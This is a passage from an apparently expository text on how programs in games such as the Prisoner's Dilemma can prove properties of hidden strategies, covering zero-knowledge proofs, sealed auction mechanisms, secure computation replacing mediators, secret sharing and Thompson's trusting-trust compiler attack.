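*Zero knowledge* means that the verifier learns nothing except that the statement is true. Cryptographers show this with a simulator, a procedure that produces convincing transcripts without the secret. It picks the challenge and the answer first, say $\beta=6$ and $\gamma=3$, then solves for the opening message, $\alpha=3^3/13^6=16$. The transcript (16, 6, 3) passes the check in step 4, and each transcript is exactly as likely to come from the simulator as from a real run. The verifier could have produced such transcripts alone, so it gains nothing from seeing a real one. A dishonest prover can't use this method, because it has to send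 $\alpha$ before it sees the challenge. The argument assumes that the verifier picks its challenge at random, as the protocol requires.

The prover can also avoid the conversation by using a hash of its opening message as the challenge. The proof is then a single file that anyone can check.

In 1994, Cramer, Damgård and Schoenmakers published an extension that lets a prover show that at least one of several commitments contains a 1 without revealing which. The prover runs one copy of the protocol for each commitment and may choose the challenges itself, as long as they add up to the verifier's. It answers honestly for one commitment that contains a 1 and uses the simulator to fake the rest. With two commitments, it might fake the second with a challenge of 6. If the verifier then sends 10, the challenge for the first has to be 4. The verifier sees two valid transcripts and can't tell which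 one is fake.

### Selling at a hidden price

In economics, a mechanism is a rule that turns players' reports into an outcome. An auction is a mechanism, and a fixed price is a very simple one. A seller usually commits to a mechanism by publishing it, but that can reveal information the seller wants to keep private. For example, a buyer who knows what a monopolist believes about demand can work out the monopolist's costs from its price.

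A mediator could keep the mechanism secret, if the mediator is reliable. Canetti and colleagues recall that Goethe wanted to learn how much a poem was worth to his publisher. He left a secret minimum price with his lawyer and invited the publisher to make an offer. The lawyer leaked the price, so the publisher could offer exactly that amount without revealing whether he would have paid more.

Their simplest protocol replaces the lawyer with commitments. Let the price be 6, from a range of 0 to 7. In binary that is 110, and the seller commits to each bit separately:

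| Bit of the price | Secret exponent | Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | $3^5=13$ |
| 1 | 2 | $3^2=9$ |
| 0 | 4 | $2^4=16$ |

The seller sends 13, 9 and 16. The buyer then states the most it would pay. If it states 7, the seller reveals the price and the three exponents. The buyer then checks the powers, and they trade at 6.

If the buyer states 2, there is no trade, and the seller has to prove that its price is at least 3. A three-bit number is at least 3 exactly when both of these hold:

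- The first or the second bit is 1.
- The first or the third bit is 1.

The seller proves each line with the "at least one of these" protocol. The buyer learns only that the price is between 3 and 7. Had Goethe used this protocol, his publisher could not have learned the price in advance, because no lawyer would have known it.

This protects only the seller's secret, because the buyer has to state its value openly. Hiding both secrets requires the two sides to compute on them jointly, which is harder.

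### Proving that honesty pays

With a single fixed price, the buyer can see that it has no reason to lie, because its report affects only whether it buys and not what it pays. Under other mechanisms, an honest report could hurt the buyer, so the seller also needs to prove that the hidden rule is incentive compatible.

Canetti and colleagues illustrate this with a seller who sets two prices, $s_1$ for a 50% chance of getting the item and $s_2$ for the remaining 50%. A buyer who reports a value of $v$ gets nothing if $v/2<s_1$. If $v/2$ is at least $s_1$ but below $s_2$, the buyer pays $s_1$ and enters a public lottery for the item. Otherwise, the buyer pays $s_1+s_2$ and gets the item for certain.

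This rule is incentive compatible exactly when $s_1\le s_2$. It fails, for example, when $s_1=5$ and $s_2=2$. A buyer with a value of 8 then gets nothing if it is honest, because half its value is only 4. If it claims a value of 10, it gets the item for 7 and gains 1.

Now let the prices be 2 and 5, with every price and value between 0 and 15. The sale goes like this:

1. **Commit.** The seller commits to each of the four bits of both prices, 0010 and 0101.
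2. **Prove the incentives.** The seller proves that $s_1\le s_2$. For each position, it shows that the bit of $s_1$ is 0, or that the bit of $s_2$ is 1, or that at some earlier position $s_1$ has a 0 and $s_2$ has a 1. In the third position the first two conditions fail, but the second position satisfies the last one. The proof doesn't reveal which condition holds.
3. **Report.** The buyer now knows that honesty is its best choice, although it has seen neither price, and reports its value.
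4. **Run and prove.** The seller announces the outcome and proves that it follows from the sealed prices.

What the buyer learns depends on its report:

| Value reported | Outcome | What the buyer can work out |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Nothing | $s_1$ is at least 2 |
| 8 | A half chance for 2 | $s_1$ is 2, and $s_2$ is more than 4 |
| 12 | The item for 7 | The prices are 1 and 6, 2 and 5, or 3 and 4 |

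In the last row the seller has to prove that the two hidden prices add up to 7. It commits to the digits it carries from one column to the next and proves that each column of the addition is right. The same method works for any calculation, because a computer breaks every calculation into steps on single bits. The prover commits to all the intermediate bits and proves each step.

The method also works for rules that involve chance. The seller commits to a random number, the buyer replies with another, and the two numbers together determine the draw, so neither party controls it. The owner of a sealed program that cooperates with probability ε could use the same procedure to show that they hadn't picked the outcome.

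### The general theorem

Canetti and colleagues prove that a designer can do all this with any mechanism, for any number of players, and for any property that it can prove formally at a reasonable length. The theorem depends on standard assumptions about which problems are hard for computers. It sets a limit $B$ on an attacker's computing power and a limit ε on its chance of success, and guarantees two things:

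- **The mechanism stays hidden.** Take two mechanisms that both have the proven properties and give the same outcome for the players' reports. Let an attacker see every message and guess which one the designer used. If $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the probabilities that it guesses "the first" when the designer used the first and the second, then $|q_1-q_2|\le\varepsilon$.
- **The designer stays committed.** Once the designer has sent its first message, the mechanism no longer depends on anything it learns later. The probability that every check succeeds and the outcome is still not the one this mechanism gives is at most ε.

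Honest players need only slightly more computing power as $B$ grows or ε shrinks. Each player sends just one message, its report, as it would with a published mechanism. More messages would give players more opportunities to threaten or manipulate each other. Canetti and colleagues say a smartwatch could handle the calculations in their pricing examples, but the general construction uses cryptographic tools that require more computation.

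The paper describes two situations that its method doesn't cover. First, the method can only prove properties that can be stated formally, so it can't prove that a rule respects the spirit of a law. Second, a buyer choosing between two competing sellers learns too little from proofs that both offers are incentive compatible, because the proofs don't show which offer is better.

### Programs that exchange proofs

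The Prisoner's Dilemma has no designer, and both players have something to hide. An earlier version of the same work let players commit to hidden strategies and prove selected properties of them, which comes close to what a program game requires. No published account seems to describe programs that reach mutual cooperation by exchanging zero-knowledge proofs, so the construction here is assembled from known parts.

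FairBot could avoid its long search for a proof if each owner supplied a proof about its own program. The other program would then only have to check that proof, which is quick.

The difficulty is deciding what to prove. Player 1 can't prove "my program cooperates", because a program that always cooperates would get 0 against a defector. It can only prove "my program cooperates if yours comes with a valid proof". But a valid proof for player 2's program must show that it cooperates if player 1's comes with a valid proof, and so on.

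A public checker that refers to itself solves this. It takes a sealed program and a proof, and accepts if the proof establishes this statement:

> The sealed program cooperates whenever it receives a sealed program and a proof that this checker accepts.

The checker can mention itself by the same trick that Howard used for his self-recognising program, so the definition is not circular in a harmful way. Each player then submits a program that contains the rule:

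> Run the checker on the other player's sealed program and proof. If it accepts, cooperate; otherwise defect.

The circle now closes:

1. Player 1 seals its program and proves the statement about it. The proof is short, because the program's own text says that it cooperates when the checker accepts. Player 1 needs to know nothing about player 2.
2. Player 2 does the same.
3. Player 1's program runs the checker on player 2's proof. The checker accepts, so the program cooperates.
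4. Player 2's program does the same with player 1's proof, and both players get 3.

FairBot has to find a proof that its opponent will in fact cooperate, which depends on what FairBot itself does. Here each proof concerns one program alone and is true whatever the other player submits, so Löb's theorem is not needed. For the same reason, it doesn't matter who hands over a proof first. Player 1's proof doesn't commit player 1 to cooperate with a player who can't produce one in return.

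To check that this is an equilibrium, let player 2 submit something else while player 1 keeps its program. If the statement is true of player 2's new program, that program cooperates when it receives player 1's valid proof, so player 2 gets at most 3. If the statement is false, player 2 has to forge a proof. Let ε be its chance of succeeding. It then gets at most 4 with probability ε and at most 1 otherwise, for an expected payoff of at most

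$$4\varepsilon+(1-\varepsilon)=1+3\varepsilon.$$

This is below 3 whenever ε is below 2/3, so in this game even a weak proof system would deter a forger. But if each proof is a single file, a forger can make many attempts in private before submitting one, so ε has to bound the chance that any of them succeeds.

Each player learns only that the other's program obeys the statement. The same sealed file can contain the player's threshold for giving in to threats without that threshold appearing in the proof. Because the statement covers every input the checker accepts, the file can't contain an exception such as "defect if the opponent is player 1". A proof that the program had cooperated in a few test games would not rule out such an exception.

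The serious objection is that if two owners each write their own checker, they will probably resolve the self-reference in different ways, and each checker will reject proofs made for the other. Both programs then defect, just as two CliqueBots do when their texts differ by a space. The players therefore still need to agree on a checker in advance, but that is much less than CliqueBot requires them to agree on. The checker contains no secrets, so everyone could adopt the same one, as browsers and websites share standards for encryption. The programs themselves can differ in language, length and everything else they do.

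The construction also cooperates with programs that always cooperate, as FairBot does, because the statement is true of those programs too. It needs a machine that gives each program the real commitment and proof and then carries out the program's choice.

### What provers can show about hidden software

The statement in the Prisoner's Dilemma is easy to prove because it follows almost directly from the program's text. Most useful claims about software are harder to prove. Model checking, an established way to prove that a system behaves correctly in every possible run, normally requires the checker to see the system. *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking* (Berrang, Giacobbe and colleagues, 2026) combines model checking with commitments and zero-knowledge proofs to keep the system secret.

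One example is a program that asks another computer for a connection. If it gets no answer, it waits longer and tries again, up to a fixed number of attempts. To prove that the program never waits forever, its owner publishes a formula that assigns a number to every state the program could be in. If that number falls with every step of waiting and can't fall below zero, the waiting has to end. The formula and the property are public, but the program's starting states and the steps it can take stay sealed.

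Berrang and colleagues give two ways to prove that the sealed program fits the formula. The explicit method lists every conceivable step that would break the rule, such as a waiting step that leaves the number unchanged. Both sides can make this list from public information. The owner then proves that the sealed program contains none of these steps. The list grows roughly with the square of the number of states, so the method is slow for large systems.

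The symbolic method requires a program whose rules are linear inequalities. A forbidden step would be a solution to a set of inequalities, some secret and some public, so the owner has to prove that no solution exists. Suppose the secret rule is $x\le2$ and a violation would need $x\ge5$, or $-x\le-5$. Adding the two inequalities gives $0\le-3$, which is impossible. By Farkas' lemma, whenever linear inequalities have no solution, some weighted sum of them gives such a contradiction. The owner proves in zero knowledge that it knows suitable weights.

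These are some of the results on a machine with 32 processor cores and 64 GiB of memory:

| System | States | Explicit: list, prove, check | Symbolic: conditions to prove | Symbolic: prove, check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Connection request** | about 780 | 57 s, 6 s, 0.6 s | 260 | 1 min, 10 s |
| **Network address request, short waits** | about 3,600 | 31 min, 1 min, 38 s | 2,847 | 25 min, 3 min |
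| **Network address request, long waits** | about 2 million | too slow | 2,847 | 25 min, 3 min |
| **Scheduler for 4 processes** | about 320 | 1 min, 0.7 s, 0.3 s | 13,746 | 68 min, 8 min |
| **Scheduler for 5 processes** | about 1,200 | 33 min, 12 s, 3 s | 38,427 | out of memory |

The time and memory the symbolic method needs depend on how many rules the program and its certificate have, not on how many states the program can reach. Longer waits therefore add nothing to the time for the address request, and a scheduler with only 1,200 states exhausts the memory.

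Simple programs for the Prisoner's Dilemma are well within these limits. Tit-for-tat, for instance, needs only two states, one for each move its opponent could have made last. A negotiator that compares offers with a secret number might also fit, if its owner can write its rules as linear inequalities. A negotiator that relies on a large neural network is far larger than anything in the table.

Wei, Ke and colleagues (2025) hide programs in a different way. They turn the program into a logical formula that is satisfiable (some assignment of true and false makes it true) only if the program can go wrong, so proving the formula unsatisfiable shows that the program is correct. Their protocol produces the formula without revealing what the program does, then proves in zero knowledge that the formula is unsatisfiable. This proof combines clauses, for example deriving "B or C" from "A or B" and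 "not A or C", until it reaches a contradiction. In tests on a standard set of problems, the time to check such a proof did not depend on how many terms the clauses contained.

Both systems are relevant here because they hide the program. According to Berrang and colleagues, earlier systems for proving unsatisfiability (2022) and theorems in the proof language Lean (2024) hide the proof but not the statement being proved. A player could use such a system to show that it has a proof of a published program's safety, but not to keep the program secret.

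The explicit method also requires a little of the trust that cryptography was supposed to remove. Its commitments depend on a secret number that someone has to generate and then destroy, and anyone who kept it could forge proofs. In practice, many parties generate the number together, so forging a proof would require all of them to collude.

### One property of one program

A missing proof is weak evidence of bad intent. Berrang and colleagues stress that their method can fail to certify a program that has the property, for example because the owner can't find a suitable formula. If players treat every missing proof as a sign of defection, some honest players will get a payoff of 1 instead of 3.

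The information an owner publishes with the proof can also reveal secrets. The formula for the connection request refers to the length of the delay and the number of attempts so far, so a reader could infer a good deal about how the hidden program works. The zero-knowledge guarantee doesn't prevent this because it covers only the commitment and the proof. Berrang and colleagues leave open how to choose statements and certificates that reveal less.

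The proof also establishes nothing beyond the statement being proved. A program that provably cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma may still attack in some other game, or pass on what it learns about its opponent. Player 1 could ask for a proof of a broader statement, but only if it can think of the danger and describe it formally. Each additional statement proved reveals more about player 2's program.

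The proof applies only to the committed program. If player 2 lets a different program choose its action, every check still succeeds and player 1 can end up with 0.

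## Can the players do without the mediator?

To give a zero-knowledge proof, a player must know the fact it is proving. The seller in Canetti and colleagues' paper could keep its price secret only because the buyer stated its value openly. If both sides hide their limits, neither knows whether a deal is possible, so neither can prove it. A mediator could compare the two limits and report whether a deal is possible. Secure computation lets the players get the same answer by exchanging messages, without revealing their limits to anyone.

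### The ideal mediator as the standard

Suppose each player $i$ has a secret input $x_i$ and wants to learn a result $f_i(x_1,\dots,x_n)$ that depends on everyone's inputs. Abraham, Dolev and Halpern (2007) point out in *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators* that this is trivial with a trusted mediator, which collects the inputs and sends each player its result. A protocol without a mediator should still let each player learn its result, but nothing about the other inputs beyond what that result implies.

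Cryptographers define security by comparing a protocol with an ideal world in which an incorruptible mediator does the computation. The protocol is secure if anything a cheater can achieve against it, a cheater could also achieve in the ideal world. To prove this, cryptographers build a simulator, as they do for zero-knowledge proofs. The simulator uses only what the mediator would have told the cheater, and it must produce results that nobody can distinguish from those of the real protocol.

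This standard permits any weakness that the mediator has, such as being unable to stop players from lying about their inputs. In *Rational Secret Sharing and Multiparty Computation*, Halpern and Teague (2004) consider players who each hold a secret bit and want to compute the exclusive or of their bits. For two players, this is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. If player 1 lies about its bit, player 2 gets the wrong answer, but player 1 can reverse that answer to get the right one.

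### A private test of whether two programs match

CliqueBot only has to check whether the other program is identical to itself. Members of an alliance might want to recognise each other by running the same long program, which they don't want outsiders to read. The following test is a standard construction, shown with the small numbers from the previous section. All arithmetic is modulo 23, where the powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps.

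Each player first hashes its program to get a number. Player 1's number is 7, and player 2's is $b$.

1. Player 1 picks a secret key, here 3, and publishes $2^3=8$.
2. Player 1 picks a random number, here 4, and sends its own number in encrypted form as the pair $(2^4,\ 8^4\cdot2^7)=(16,3)$. To decrypt a pair, player 1 raises the first entry to the power 3 and divides the second entry by the result. Here that gives $2^7$.
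3. Player 2 divides the second entry by $2^b$. The pair now hides $2^{7-b}$, which is 1 if the numbers match.
4. Player 2 raises both entries to a secret random power from 1 to 10, here 5. It then multiplies the pair by a fresh encryption of 1, here $(2^3,8^3)=(8,6)$, so that player 1 can't work out which power it used.
5. Player 1 decrypts the pair it gets back. The programs match if the result is 1.

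| | Player 2's number is 7 | Player 2's number is 9 |
|---|---|---|
| **After dividing** | (16, 2) | (16, 12) |
| **After raising to the power 5** | (6, 9) | (6, 18) |
| **After multiplying by (8, 6)** | (2, 8) | (2, 16) |
| **What player 1 decrypts** | 1, a match | 2, no match |

In the second case, player 1 can't get from 2 back to 9. Because player 2 chose its power at random, each of the ten values other than 1 was equally likely, whatever the non-matching number was. So a "no" reveals only that player 2's number isn't 7. (A real version would use a huge prime and long hashes, so that different programs would practically never share a number.)

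Even a yes-or-no answer can reveal too much if a player can repeat the test. If player 1 knows everything in player 2's program except its threshold for giving in to threats, player 1 can try the 201 possible versions one by one, as it could with a hash computed without a random string. A "yes" means the two texts match, so player 1 then knows player 2's whole program. An ideal mediator would reveal just as much, so the test meets that standard, but the players still need to limit the number of attempts.

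The test as described also works only if both players follow the steps. Player 2 could ignore player 1's message and return a fresh encryption of 1, which player 1 would read as a match. If player 1 then cooperated, player 2 could defect and get 4. The usual remedy is for each player to commit to its number and prove in zero knowledge, after every message, that it followed the steps. Player 1 also has to prove that it decrypted correctly, since player 2 learns the result only from player 1.

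### Replacing a mediator that gives advice

Encryption of this kind can also replace the mediator behind a correlated equilibrium, who privately recommends an action to each player. *A Cryptographic Solution to a Game Theoretic Problem* (Dodis, Halevi and Rabin, 2000) illustrates this with the game of Chicken. If both players back down, each gets 4. If only one dares, that player gets 5 and the other gets 1. If both dare, they get nothing. A mediator can pick one of the three outcomes in which at least one player backs down, each with probability 1/3, and tell each player only their own move. Following the advice is an equilibrium that gives each player 3⅓ on average. Without private advice, the best equilibrium with equal expected payoffs is to toss a coin to decide who dares, which gives each player 3 on average.

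To do this without a mediator, the players need to pick a pair of moves at random from a public list, with each learning only its own move:

1. Player 1 shuffles the list, encrypts every move separately, and sends the encrypted list to player 2.
2. Player 2 picks one pair. It re-encrypts player 1's move from that pair, so that player 1 can't recognise its place on the list, and sends it back.
3. Player 1 decrypts this to learn its own move. It then reveals player 2's moves for the whole list, in shuffled order.
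4. Player 2 looks up the pair that it picked and reads its own move.

Player 2 backs down in two of the three pairs of moves on the list, once when player 1 also backs down and once when player 1 dares. Because of the shuffle, player 2 can't tell these two pairs apart, so a recommendation to back down doesn't reveal player 1's move. Each player also proves that it followed the steps. The protocol needs five messages and about $\tfrac32nk$ re-encryptions, where $n$ is the length of the list and $k$ sets the level of security. For Chicken, with $n=3$ and $k=128$, that is 576 re-encryptions.

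The general theorem covers every correlated equilibrium of every two-player game. It assumes that secure two-party protocols exist, that the players have limited computing power, that they can talk before they play, and that they ignore negligible gains. The limit on computing power is essential, because Imre Bárány had shown that two players with unlimited computing power can gain nothing from talking beyond a random choice among the game's Nash equilibria. He also showed that, without the limit, it takes at least four players to replace the mediator with conversation.

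In the Prisoner's Dilemma this achieves nothing, because the only correlated equilibrium is mutual defection. The theorems that follow don't help there either, because their mediators also only send messages and leave the players to choose their own moves. Secure computation can examine the two programs in place of the sealed arena, but something else has to make the players act on the result.

### How many players can misbehave?

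With more players, some may collude and others may behave unpredictably. Abraham, Dolev and colleagues (2006), in *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory*, measure how much of this an agreement can withstand:

- It is **$k$-resilient** if no coalition of up to $k$ players can deviate in a way that benefits any of its members.
- It is **$t$-immune** if up to $t$ players can do anything at all without lowering the others' payoffs.
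- It is **$(k,t)$-robust** if it withstands both at once.

A Nash equilibrium is 1-resilient. The second property allows for faulty computers and for players whose goals nobody else understands, such as people who share files on a network although they gain nothing from it.

The 2007 paper by Abraham and colleagues gives the number of players $n$ that can replace any mediator whose plan is $(k,t)$-robust. The last two columns apply the formulas to one selfish player, without and with one unpredictable player:

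| Players needed | What this assumes | $k=1,\ t=0$ | $k=1,\ t=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $n>3k+3t$ | Private channels between players | 4 | 7 |
| $n>2k+3t$ | Also known payoffs and a punishment | 3 | 6 |
| $n>2k+2t$ | Private channels and a way to broadcast to everyone | 3 | 5 |
| $n>k+3t$ | Private channels and cryptography | 2 | 5 |
| $n>k+t$ | Also a registry of public keys | 2 | 3 |

In the last three rows, a player may still gain a small amount ε by deviating. A punishment here is a plan that leaves every player worse off than the agreed outcome, even if up to $k+t$ players don't take part. The bounds are tight, in the sense that with fewer players, some game has a mediated equilibrium that talk alone can't reproduce under the same assumptions.

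Only the cryptographic rows allow two players, but the protocol's expected length must then depend on the payoffs or on ε. An earlier two-player protocol that did not depend on the payoffs therefore could not be correct in general. For three players, no protocol with a fixed maximum number of rounds works in every game, even with a punishment, which rules out an earlier three-player protocol that had one.

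All these protocols assume that messages arrive on schedule. If messages can take arbitrarily long, a player can't tell a slow partner from a silent one. *Lower Bounds Implementing Mediators in Asynchronous Systems* (2021) gives a corresponding guarantee for $n>4(k+t)$, which it credits to a 2019 article. When $k+t=1$, this requires five players, where the first row needs four.

In 2005, Sergei Izmalkov, Silvio Micali and Matt Lepinski used physical envelopes and ballot boxes instead of encryption. According to Abraham and colleagues, their method can replace any mediator exactly, without a small error ε. Every equilibrium of the game with the mediator has a counterpart in the game without one, and vice versa. The result covers deviations by single players and requires a punishment. The method suits people who can meet in a room and watch the envelopes and ballot boxes, but standard cryptography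 can't reproduce them for programs that communicate over a network.

The players still have to trust something. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that their results move trust from the mediator to the communication channels and, in the last row, to whoever runs the registry of keys. They think players may often find these easier to trust than an intermediary, especially on the internet, where groups form and change too quickly to hire one.

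### Learning the result first

An ideal mediator could give both players their results at the same time. In a protocol, someone has to send the last message, and by then the sender may already know the result. In the equality test, player 1 could decrypt the result and stop without telling player 2. Cryptographers call a protocol fair if no player can do this.

Richard Cleve proved in 1986 that two parties can't achieve complete fairness even for a coin toss. Each party needs a fallback result in case the other one stops. Before any messages, the two fallbacks are independent, so they agree half the time. By the end, they always agree. If the protocol has $r$ rounds with two messages each, some message must raise the chance of agreement by at least $1/(4r)$. The party about to send that message can look at its own fallback and stop if it doesn't like it. This can bias the other party's coin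 by an amount on the order of $1/r$, which shrinks as the protocol gets longer but never reaches zero.

This is why the ideal world in Dodis and colleagues' proof lets one player stop the mediator after seeing its own recommendation. But they argue that early stopping does no harm in a game, because the players still have to move after the conversation ends. If player 1 stops, player 2 holds it to its minimax payoff. In Chicken, player 2 does this by daring, which leaves player 1 with at most 1. Even the worse of the two recommendations is worth 2.5 to player 1, so a rational player doesn't stop.

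This punishment can be an empty threat, because carrying it out may also hurt the punisher. In *Sequential Rationality in Cryptographic Protocols*, Gradwohl, Livne and Rosen avoid empty threats by punishing with the Nash equilibrium that is worst for the player who stopped. Once the players expect that equilibrium, neither gains by departing from it.

Halpern and colleagues use a similar punishment in a simple protocol, which could replace the traffic light at the crossing described earlier:

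1. Driver 1 seals a 0 or a 1 in a cryptographic commitment.
2. Driver 2 announces a 0 or a 1.
3. Driver 1 opens the commitment. If the two numbers match, driver 1 goes, and otherwise driver 2 goes.

Driver 1 learns the result first and could refuse to open the commitment after losing. Both drivers would then play the equilibrium in which each goes with probability 2/13, which is worth about 0.15 to driver 1. Waiting while driver 2 goes is worth 1, so driver 1 opens the commitment.

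*Limits on the Power of Cryptographic Cheap Talk*, by Hubáček, Nielsen and Rosen, identifies a limit to this method. Players can replace a mediator without empty threats exactly when no recommendation is worth less to a player than that player's worst Nash equilibrium. Suppose a plan is worth 5 on average, but one of its recommendations is worth only 3. The game's only Nash equilibrium is for both to play safe, which gives each of them 4, while playing safe alone gives 2.5. With a mediator, a player who receives the bad recommendation follows it, because 3 is better than 2.5. Without one, the player who learns its recommendation first can stop the protocol if the recommendation is bad, and then both play safe and it gets 4. The paper proves that games with this problem exist whenever each player has four or more actions. In some of them, both players would prefer the plan they can't carry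 out.

### Sharing a secret among selfish players

Sometimes the players want the result of the computation itself. Halpern and Teague studied this case using secret sharing, which Adi Shamir invented to split a secret so that a certain number of people can recover it together.

Two people can share a secret number from 0 to 10 by making it the intercept of a line with a random slope. If the secret is 5 and the slope is 2, the shares are $5+2=7$ and $5+2\cdot2=9$, with all arithmetic modulo 11. The person holding 7 learns nothing about the secret from that share alone, because every possible secret fits some slope. Together, they can subtract the shares to find the slope, $9-7=2$, and then recover the secret, $7-2=5$.

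Suppose each player most wants to learn the secret and also prefers that the other doesn't. They are supposed to send their shares at the same time. Sending a share doesn't affect whether the other player sends its own, and it can only help the other player learn the secret. So withholding weakly dominates sending, and neither player sends anything.

More rounds don't help if the players know when the protocol must end, for the same reason that repeating the Prisoner's Dilemma a known number of times doesn't help. Halpern and Teague prove this for every secret-sharing protocol with a known maximum length, and extend it to secure computation of any result that depends on the inputs. In 2004, all the standard protocols had a known maximum length.

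The remedy is to hide which round matters. Abraham and colleagues' 2006 version, which also works for two players, runs as follows:

1. A secret random draw makes each round real with probability α.
2. In a real round the players receive fresh shares of the secret. In any other round they receive shares of 0, which everyone knows is not the secret.
3. They exchange their shares simultaneously and combine them. If the result is 0, they go on to the next round.
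4. If anyone withholds a share or sends a false one that others detect, everyone stops for good.

The players can carry out the draw and the dealing by secure computation, without a mediator. A player who withholds a share is the only one to learn the secret if the round is real, but otherwise the protocol ends and that player learns nothing.

To use familiar numbers, let learning the secret together be worth 3 to each player, learning it alone 4, and nobody learning it 1. Withholding then has an expected payoff of at most

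$$4\alpha+(1-\alpha)=1+3\alpha,$$

which is no better than 3 if α is at most 2/3. At α = 2/3 the protocol lasts 1.5 rounds on average. If learning the secret alone were worth 100 instead, α could be at most 2/99, and the average would be about 50 rounds.

Whoever sets α therefore needs to know roughly how much each player would gain by cheating. That could be a problem if a buyer's private information is the value of the secret. Simultaneous exchange also matters, because a player who saw the other's share first could check whether the round was real before deciding what to send.

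### What stopping does to a conditional commitment

Suppose two players in the Prisoner's Dilemma have each bound themselves to cooperate if a secure computation returns "yes". The commitment also has to make them defect if no result arrives. If it defaulted to cooperation, a player who learned a "yes" first could stop the computation before the other player saw the result, defect, and get 4. When the default is defection, stopping early gets that player at most 1, while finishing would bring 3. But a lost connection then leaves two honest players with 1 each instead of 3, and often neither can tell the lost connection from cheating.

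This default is less reliable when the computation reveals something valuable. In the war example, punishment would leave country 1 with 50, or with 55 if it had already learned where country 2's weak point was. If an early message revealed the location, country 1 could stop and get 55. A plan that gave it 52 would therefore work only if country 1 couldn't learn the location before completing its part. This means unfair protocols can sustain fewer agreements than a fair mediator could.

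A deposit can make both stopping and disobeying the verdict expensive. Hubáček and Yeo, in *On Cryptographic Cheap Talk with Smart Contracts* (2026), use a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that holds the players' money and follows published rules. It works for any outcome that the players couldn't change without making one of them worse off, and so it covers mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma:

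1. Each player deposits its highest possible payoff, minus its lowest payoff under the plan, plus 1. Here that is $4-3+1=2$.
2. The contract publishes the plan, here mutual cooperation, and the players make their moves.
3. Each player tells the contract whether the other kept to the plan. The contract destroys the deposit of any player whom the other reports.

A defector gains 1 in the game but loses its deposit of 2, so it ends with 2 instead of the 3 it would get by cooperating. The contract has no access to the game, so it relies on the players to observe and report each other's moves, and a player whose defection goes unseen keeps its deposit. Relying on reports also lets either player extort an honest partner by threatening to report it falsely. Hubáček and Yeo argue that this threat fails in a single game if the plan gives both players equal payoffs, as mutual cooperation does. They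 assume that the players' identities are known and that courts can penalise extortion.

### Running a test on an encrypted program

The equality test let player 2 do simple arithmetic on a number it couldn't read. Fully homomorphic encryption extends this to any calculation. In principle, player 2 could use it to examine player 1's whole program without seeing the code:

1. Player 1 encrypts its source code with its own key and sends it to player 2.
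2. Player 2 runs a validator on the encrypted code. The validator is a program that outputs 1 if the code looks trustworthy and 0 if it doesn't, and it signs this output with player 2's private signing key. Everything remains encrypted, so player 2 can't read the answer.
3. Player 2 sends the encrypted answer to player 1.
4. Player 1 decrypts it, checks that it contains only a signed bit and not, for example, a copy of the code, and sends it back.
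5. Player 2 checks the signature. Player 1 can't forge it, so the bit must have come from the validator.

This protocol needs no computer that both players trust, unlike the arena and the spur safe. Player 2's signing key never leaves player 2's machine in readable form, but the encryption scheme must also keep player 1 from extracting the key from the answer it decrypts. To check both programs, the players run the protocol once in each direction.

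The flaw is that player 1 can check only the form of the answer. A validator that tests whether the program gives in to a threat of 100 also returns one signed bit, and player 1 would decrypt it and hand it over. Eight such tests would again be enough to find the threshold. Player 2 can't learn the answers by comparing encrypted bits, because a good scheme encrypts the same bit differently every time, so it has to ask player 1 for each one, but player 1 can't tell an honest question from a hostile one.

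The signature can leak more than the bit, because many signature schemes allow several valid signatures for the same message, and the validator could choose among them according to the threshold. Player 1 should therefore insist on a scheme that allows only one valid signature per message.

The players could repair the main flaw by agreeing on a public validator and having player 2 prove in zero knowledge that it ran that validator on the encrypted code. Player 1 would check the proof before decrypting anything. But a public validator also makes homomorphic encryption unnecessary, because player 1 can run the validator on its own code and prove in zero knowledge that its sealed program passes.

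The encrypted test is therefore most useful when player 2 wants to keep the validator secret, perhaps so that player 1 can't write a program that passes without being trustworthy. To protect a secret such as the threshold, player 2 could commit to the validator and prove that its output never changes when only the threshold changes. However, player 1 would have to name every secret it wanted to protect, and player 2 could still test for anything else.

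Computational overhead is a further obstacle. Unlike an ordinary program, an encrypted computation can't stop as soon as it finds the answer without revealing something about the data. It has to run for as long as the worst case would take and follow both branches of every decision that depends on hidden data. Hubáček and Yeo wrote in 2026 that the overhead of secure computation among several parties becomes prohibitive on a blockchain, and even off it when speed matters. The equality test needs only a few powers and multiplications, so it is already practical for players to check whether two programs are identical. Checking whether an unfamiliar program is trustworthy takes far more computation, and it also requires a validator that can recognise trustworthiness.

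## How does anyone know that the checked program is the one that acts?

Every theorem so far assumes that the program a player submits is the one that makes the move. But player 2 could publish one program and run another, replace the program after the check, or leave it running and make the real move by hand. Studying the published text won't reveal any of these tricks.

Player 1 could try to observe what player 2's machine is running. Player 2 could help by moving its program to a single isolated computer and letting player 1 copy the memory, but this is difficult if the program is spread over thousands of machines. Player 1 could also audit the machine's records afterwards, but would learn only that the published code ran, not whether other code ran alongside it.

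Limits on player 2's computing speed offer a partial remedy. If player 1 knows how much computing power player 2 has, it can demand a calculation that uses all the power the published program leaves free. It can also send a test that takes, say, 10 seconds on the agreed chip and at least 20 on any machine imitating that chip. A correct answer after 10.5 seconds then suggests that the chip is real. Both tests assume that player 1 knows the fastest method available to player 2, so a hidden computer or a better algorithm would defeat them.

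### Trusting trust

Even an honest owner can be wrong about what its machine is running. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, demonstrated this in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. His example uses a compiler, the program that translates source code into instructions for the processor:

1. Change the compiler so that it adds a secret password whenever it translates the program that checks logins.
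2. Change it again so that it adds both changes whenever it translates a compiler.
3. Install this altered compiler, then restore the original source code.

The source code is now clean, but the installed compiler will insert both changes into every compiler it builds from that code. The second change has to reproduce its own text, as Howard's self-recognising program does.

A compiler altered in this way could make CliqueBot defect even though the source code both players read shows no sign of it. The players could instead compare the instructions the processor runs, but the processor itself might be faulty, and Thompson warned that flaws get harder to detect at lower levels. Any check therefore has to stop at some component that both players accept without checking.

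### Making the move inside the checked environment

One way to ensure that the checked program is the one that acts is to have the system that checks it also make the move. Bill and Rose did this when they gave both caps to a friend, and a smart contract can do the same with money.

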